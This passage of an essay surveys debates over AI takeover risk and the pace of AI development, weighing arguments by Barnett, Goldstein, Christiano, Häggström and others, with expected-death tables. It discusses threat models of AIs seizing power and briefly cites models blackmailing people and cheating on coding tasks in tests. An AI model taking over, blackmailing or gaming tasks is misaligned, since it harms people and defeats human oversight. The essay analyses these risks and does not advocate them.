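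An exchange between Barnett and Dai partly inspired Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, which applies the same kind of model to AIs with broadly human abilities. Goldstein agrees that most conflicts don't end in war, but thinks the usual causes of war would be unusually strong in this one:

- Each side could easily misjudge its chances, because AI abilities are hard to measure and nobody has fought such a war before.
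- The AIs would keep getting stronger, so people could not trust them to keep a deal that they would soon be able to improve on by force.
- Human enemies can agree to spare each other's cities and civilians. AIs may have neither, which makes it harder to settle on limits that both sides would respect.

One of Goldstein's remedies is to cap improvements in AI capabilities. So someone could accept Barnett's view of why wars happen and still conclude that AI should advance more slowly.

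Barnett's argument is also weaker when AIs are so much stronger than people that people can't put up a fight. Greenblatt fears that AIs could boil the oceans while building factories. Those AIs would not be going to war with anyone, so the losses from a war would not deter them. A reader of Goldstein's paper similarly objected that nobody can negotiate with a hurricane or an incoming asteroid, and that AI might be that sort of disaster.

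Barnett would answer that AIs are unlikely to become so dominant. He thinks the ability needed to take over the world rises with the general level of technology. Someone who invents a gun gains little power if everyone else soon has guns, and a very smart AI gains little if the world is full of very smart AIs. He adds that one could pick out a group of people who together control more than 99% of the world's wealth. They could rule everyone else if they acted together, but they don't, and AIs might not either. Dung accepts that the outcome is hard to predict if AIs are uncoordinated or care somewhat about people, but he finds it plausible that a single, sufficiently powerful agent with no concern for others would try to take control.

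Later that month, Barnett listed some of his less common opinions about AI risk in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, a forum thread he had started in 2020. He expects AIs with different goals to campaign for legal rights instead of trying to overthrow governments. With those rights, they could take jobs and buy what they want.

Elsewhere he compares people in such a world to pensioners, who own a lot of wealth they couldn't physically defend, yet society doesn't rob them. AIs would have their own reason to protect this norm, since newer models would one day make each of them obsolete. A critic objected that an AI that could get away with theft would benefit from it regardless of what happened to the norm. Barnett replied that laws would deal with individual thieves, and that he was talking about a collective decision to seize a whole group's property. That is a fair answer about theft, but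 the comparison still depends on AIs seeing people as fellow members of their society. Fear of ending up like cattle doesn't make humans protect them. Barnett says this is because animals can't sign contracts or share a legal system with people, while AIs could.

### Doubts that AIs would turn on people

Barnett founded Mechanize, a startup that makes training environments for AI systems, with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) replies to Yudkowsky and Soares's book and mostly defends the first claim, that AIs will not turn on people.

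Barnett and colleagues attack the book's comparison between training an AI and evolution. Evolution can shape behaviour only through genes, which contain nothing that an animal learns during its life. Training adjusts every connection in an AI's network directly, so they think it is more like how a human brain learns. One can predict that a child raised where everyone thinks lending money at interest is immoral will think so too. They expect training to shape AIs just as predictably.

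Yudkowsky and Soares saw signs of alien motives in AI misbehaviour, such as models blackmailing people in tests, cheating on coding tasks or praising Hitler. The Mechanize founders answer that humans do all these things, and that models do them rarely. They also reject the idea that people will have only one try at making superintelligence safe. They argue that AIs will pass through a stage similar to Microsoft's today, too powerful for anyone to simply switch off but unable to easily take over the world, and that people can find and fix problems then.

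Humanlike motives are weak evidence that an AI won't take over, because humans have often seized power. They are better evidence that a takeover would leave survivors. Christiano similarly lists imitation of humans among the things that might make an AI slightly kind. The Mechanize founders' essay does not consider takeovers that leave some people alive.

### A catastrophe of replacement

The third claim is Barnett's answer to people who think even a tiny risk of extinction outweighs everything else. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom estimated that a civilisation that spread through space could eventually support far more than 10²³ human lives, or over 12 trillion for each person alive today. By this reasoning, lowering the chance of extinction by one part in 12 trillion would be worth more than saving everyone on Earth, so no benefit to living people could justify any extra risk.

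In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) replies that this reasoning suits asteroids better than AI. An asteroid that wiped out complex life could leave nobody to settle the galaxy, whereas AIs that destroyed humanity would presumably carry on, build their own civilisation and perhaps spread through space. He calls this a "catastrophe of replacement". It would be an absolute disaster for the eight billion people alive, but he thinks it would be local and short-term, and that people should weigh it against the lives AI could save.

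According to this argument, the larger future would remain even if everyone died. Greenblatt argues nearly the reverse, that people might survive a takeover but most of the value of the future would still be lost. Both positions separate the fate of living people from the fate of the universe, but they differ on what AIs would do with the universe.

Some people object that AIs might not be conscious, so a universe full of them could be worthless. Barnett sees no reason why only biological brains should matter morally. Even if he is wrong about that, he says, supporters of delay would have to show that a delay would permanently improve the far future, not just postpone the day when AIs run the world. He doubts that anyone can predict such effects, since experts can't agree on what a housing policy will do in 20 years.

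In the comments, Charlie Guthmann disputed both points. Somebody who visited Earth five million years ago and learned that humans were coming could not have predicted much detail about chimpanzees, but might have guessed that humans would dominate and, less confidently, that there would be fewer chimpanzees. Guthmann also has values that still apply after death, such as not wanting those 10²³ lives to be full of torture, and suspects that an AI that had just wiped out humanity would use the universe badly by those values. If the far future is too uncertain for that judgement, it is also too uncertain to judge that a replacement civilisation would be worth having.

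Barnett can accept that last point, because he wants to decide the question by its effects on people alive now. His argument shows that the 10²³ lives don't automatically settle the question, but not that a future run by AIs would be as good as one run by people. Anyone who expects an AI-run future to be even slightly worse can still count a takeover as an enormous loss.

Other people are more enthusiastic about replacement. On 5 October 2026, Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main software, so humanity's role in this metaphor is to get AI running. Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many people took Musk to mean that AI should replace humans. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the post terrifying. Barnett,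 by contrast, says he is concerned about replacement and takes the possibility seriously.

### Lives lost while waiting

If only people alive today count, the length of a delay matters. Barnett would accept a one-year delay if it lowered the chance of extinction by ten percentage points. He would not accept a ten-year delay to lower it by one point because, by his estimate, nearly a billion people whom faster medicine might have saved would die in that time. His estimate is somewhat high, since at the current rate of about 170,000 deaths a day, roughly 620 million people would die in ten years from all causes.

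Readers can check both examples to see whether it matters if people survive. The last column covers the case where delay lowers the chance of a takeover by the same number of points, but a takeover kills only half of humanity.

| Delay | Reduction in risk | Deaths during the delay | Expected deaths avoided if everyone would die | Expected deaths avoided if half would die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 points | 62 million | 800 million | 400 million |
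| 10 years | 1 point | 620 million | 80 million | 40 million |

Barnett's answers are right by this measure in both columns. But he chose easy cases, and the dispute is over the wide range of cases between them. A one-year delay breaks even by lowering the chance of a takeover by about 0.8 percentage points if a takeover would kill everyone, and by about 1.6 points if it would kill half.

He also argues that the danger and the benefits come together, because an AI capable enough to kill everyone could also cure ageing. It would have that ability, but after taking over it might not use it to help people. The benefits are much more certain if people stay in control.

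One commenter, Guy Raveh, suggested speeding up scientific tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, while slowing down chatbots. Barnett doubts that better medical AI would be enough. He says that spending more on medical research in 1925 would not have put MRI scanners in hospitals, because the scanners also depended on other industries, such as liquid helium production. He expects the largest gains from general-purpose AIs, and thinks their ability to do many kinds of work makes them both useful and risky.

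In a discussion of Bostrom's paper on timing, Barnett admitted that his case for acceleration depends largely on the risk being low. In his 2024 list, he wrote that he probably would not cure ageing if doing so raised the chance of extinction by about 40 percentage points. Under Bostrom's simplest model, an increase of more than twice that would be acceptable.

Barnett estimates a 4% chance of extinction, which means 320 million expected deaths. Someone could accept that estimate and still consider the problem extremely urgent. Barnett doubts that delaying AI would lower the risk much, because planes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer when people used them widely, noticed what went wrong and fixed it.

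A commenter who posts as titotal agreed that people adapt to a technology as it spreads, but pointed out that adapting is harder when change is very quick. If safety comes from experience, people need time to gain that experience. This supports releasing AI gradually, which is compatible with developing it more slowly than now. The argument from experience also assumes that people can fix their mistakes, which they could not do after a takeover.

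### Who cites the survival forecasts

Advocates of faster AI rarely seem to cite the researchers who expect people to survive a takeover. The Mechanize founders wrote that the AI safety community has no standard argument to answer, so they answered its "central figure", Yudkowsky, along with Soares. They don't mention Christiano, Shulman or Greenblatt. Barnett knows Greenblatt's views, since the two have argued about how much risk would justify a year's delay. But his own case starts from the economics of war and low odds of takeover, and neither point depends on predicting that people would survive one.

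Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, debated Kokotajlo on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November 2026. Early in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil brings up Christiano to disagree with him. Christiano and Kokotajlo take more seriously than Erdil does the idea that AIs could soon improve AI research so fast that superintelligence arrives without many more chips. Erdil puts the chance of this at perhaps 10 to 20% over the next three years.

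The same debate shows how easily people confuse a takeover with extinction. Patel introduced Kokotajlo as someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo corrected him, saying that he expects misaligned AIs to be running the world in a couple of years unless companies slow down substantially, but doesn't think it likely that everyone will be dead by then. Erdil and Kokotajlo also disagreed about how well such AIs would treat people, and how much it matters that today's models mostly seem nice.

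The clearest case of borrowing is in Bostrom's paper on timing, which cites Christiano and Greenblatt in a footnote, though Bostrom is not a typical advocate of faster AI.

Anyone who does borrow the forecast should take all of it. Suppose a year's delay would remove a tenth of the risk of takeover, while 62 million people die of other causes:

| Forecast | Expected deaths avoided by a year's delay |
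|---|---|
| 22% chance of takeover, half of people die (Christiano's 2023 figures) | 88 million |
| 4% chance of takeover, everyone dies | 32 million |
| 4% chance of takeover, half of people die | 16 million |

The first row is the only one in which the delay saves more people than die during it. Someone who combined Christiano's estimate of survivors with a low chance of takeover would end up in the last row, with a stronger case for speed than either forecast supports by itself. Christiano himself gives takeover a much higher chance.

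Christiano's view of the near future has become more alarming. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview from November, he said the risk of a takeover within the next year was more like 10% than 1%. He thought it would be significantly higher than 10% if developers moved as fast as they could, without precautions that slowed them down. If his old estimate that half of takeovers would kill most people still holds, a 10% risk means several hundred million expected deaths from a takeover that begins within a year, compared with the about 62 million people who will die in that year anyway.

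An advocate of faster AI can quote Christiano on survivors, but he expects a takeover to be terrible and wants AI companies to slow down. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano sees a 50% chance of disaster if companies press ahead as fast as they can. He wants them to pause work on better algorithms for the most advanced AI until their security and alignment methods are ready.

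### Häggström on consent

In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström criticises two optimists, Bostrom for his paper on timing and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, for his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. Häggström reads both works as arguments for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. He does not discuss Barnett.

Häggström accepts that an aligned superintelligence could probably extend lives enormously. But like other critics, he objects that Bostrom's paper leaves out future generations and much else that people care about. He guesses that few ordinary people, if asked, would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000, and that most would find the question bizarre.

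He doesn't give survey evidence for this, but his main point is that somebody ought to ask. He thinks requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he proposes requiring consent from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence. He complains that Bostrom's paper never discusses consent.

Häggström anticipates the reply that Bostrom was only exploring one moral view, but finds it unsatisfactory. He thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this half of the analysis first and postponing the half about future generations, even though it may then be too late. He is especially worried that policymakers will take the paper literally, and that it will encourage Amodei, who already writes that there is "no time to lose". Häggström praises Amodei for speaking openly about the risks, but criticizes him for dismissing theoretical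 arguments for catastrophe on the basis of his experience building AI without explaining what that experience showed.

The demand for consent does not depend on how many people would die. Survivors of a takeover would have lost control of their future without agreeing to it, and those who died would not have agreed either. Barnett also appeals to freedom, but he uses it to argue against slowing AI down. He starts from a "presumption of liberty" for people who want to innovate, and points out that governments would have to use coercion to slow them down. People who die waiting for a cure may not have agreed to wait. But a government can end a pause if voters turn against it, while voters could not undo a takeover.
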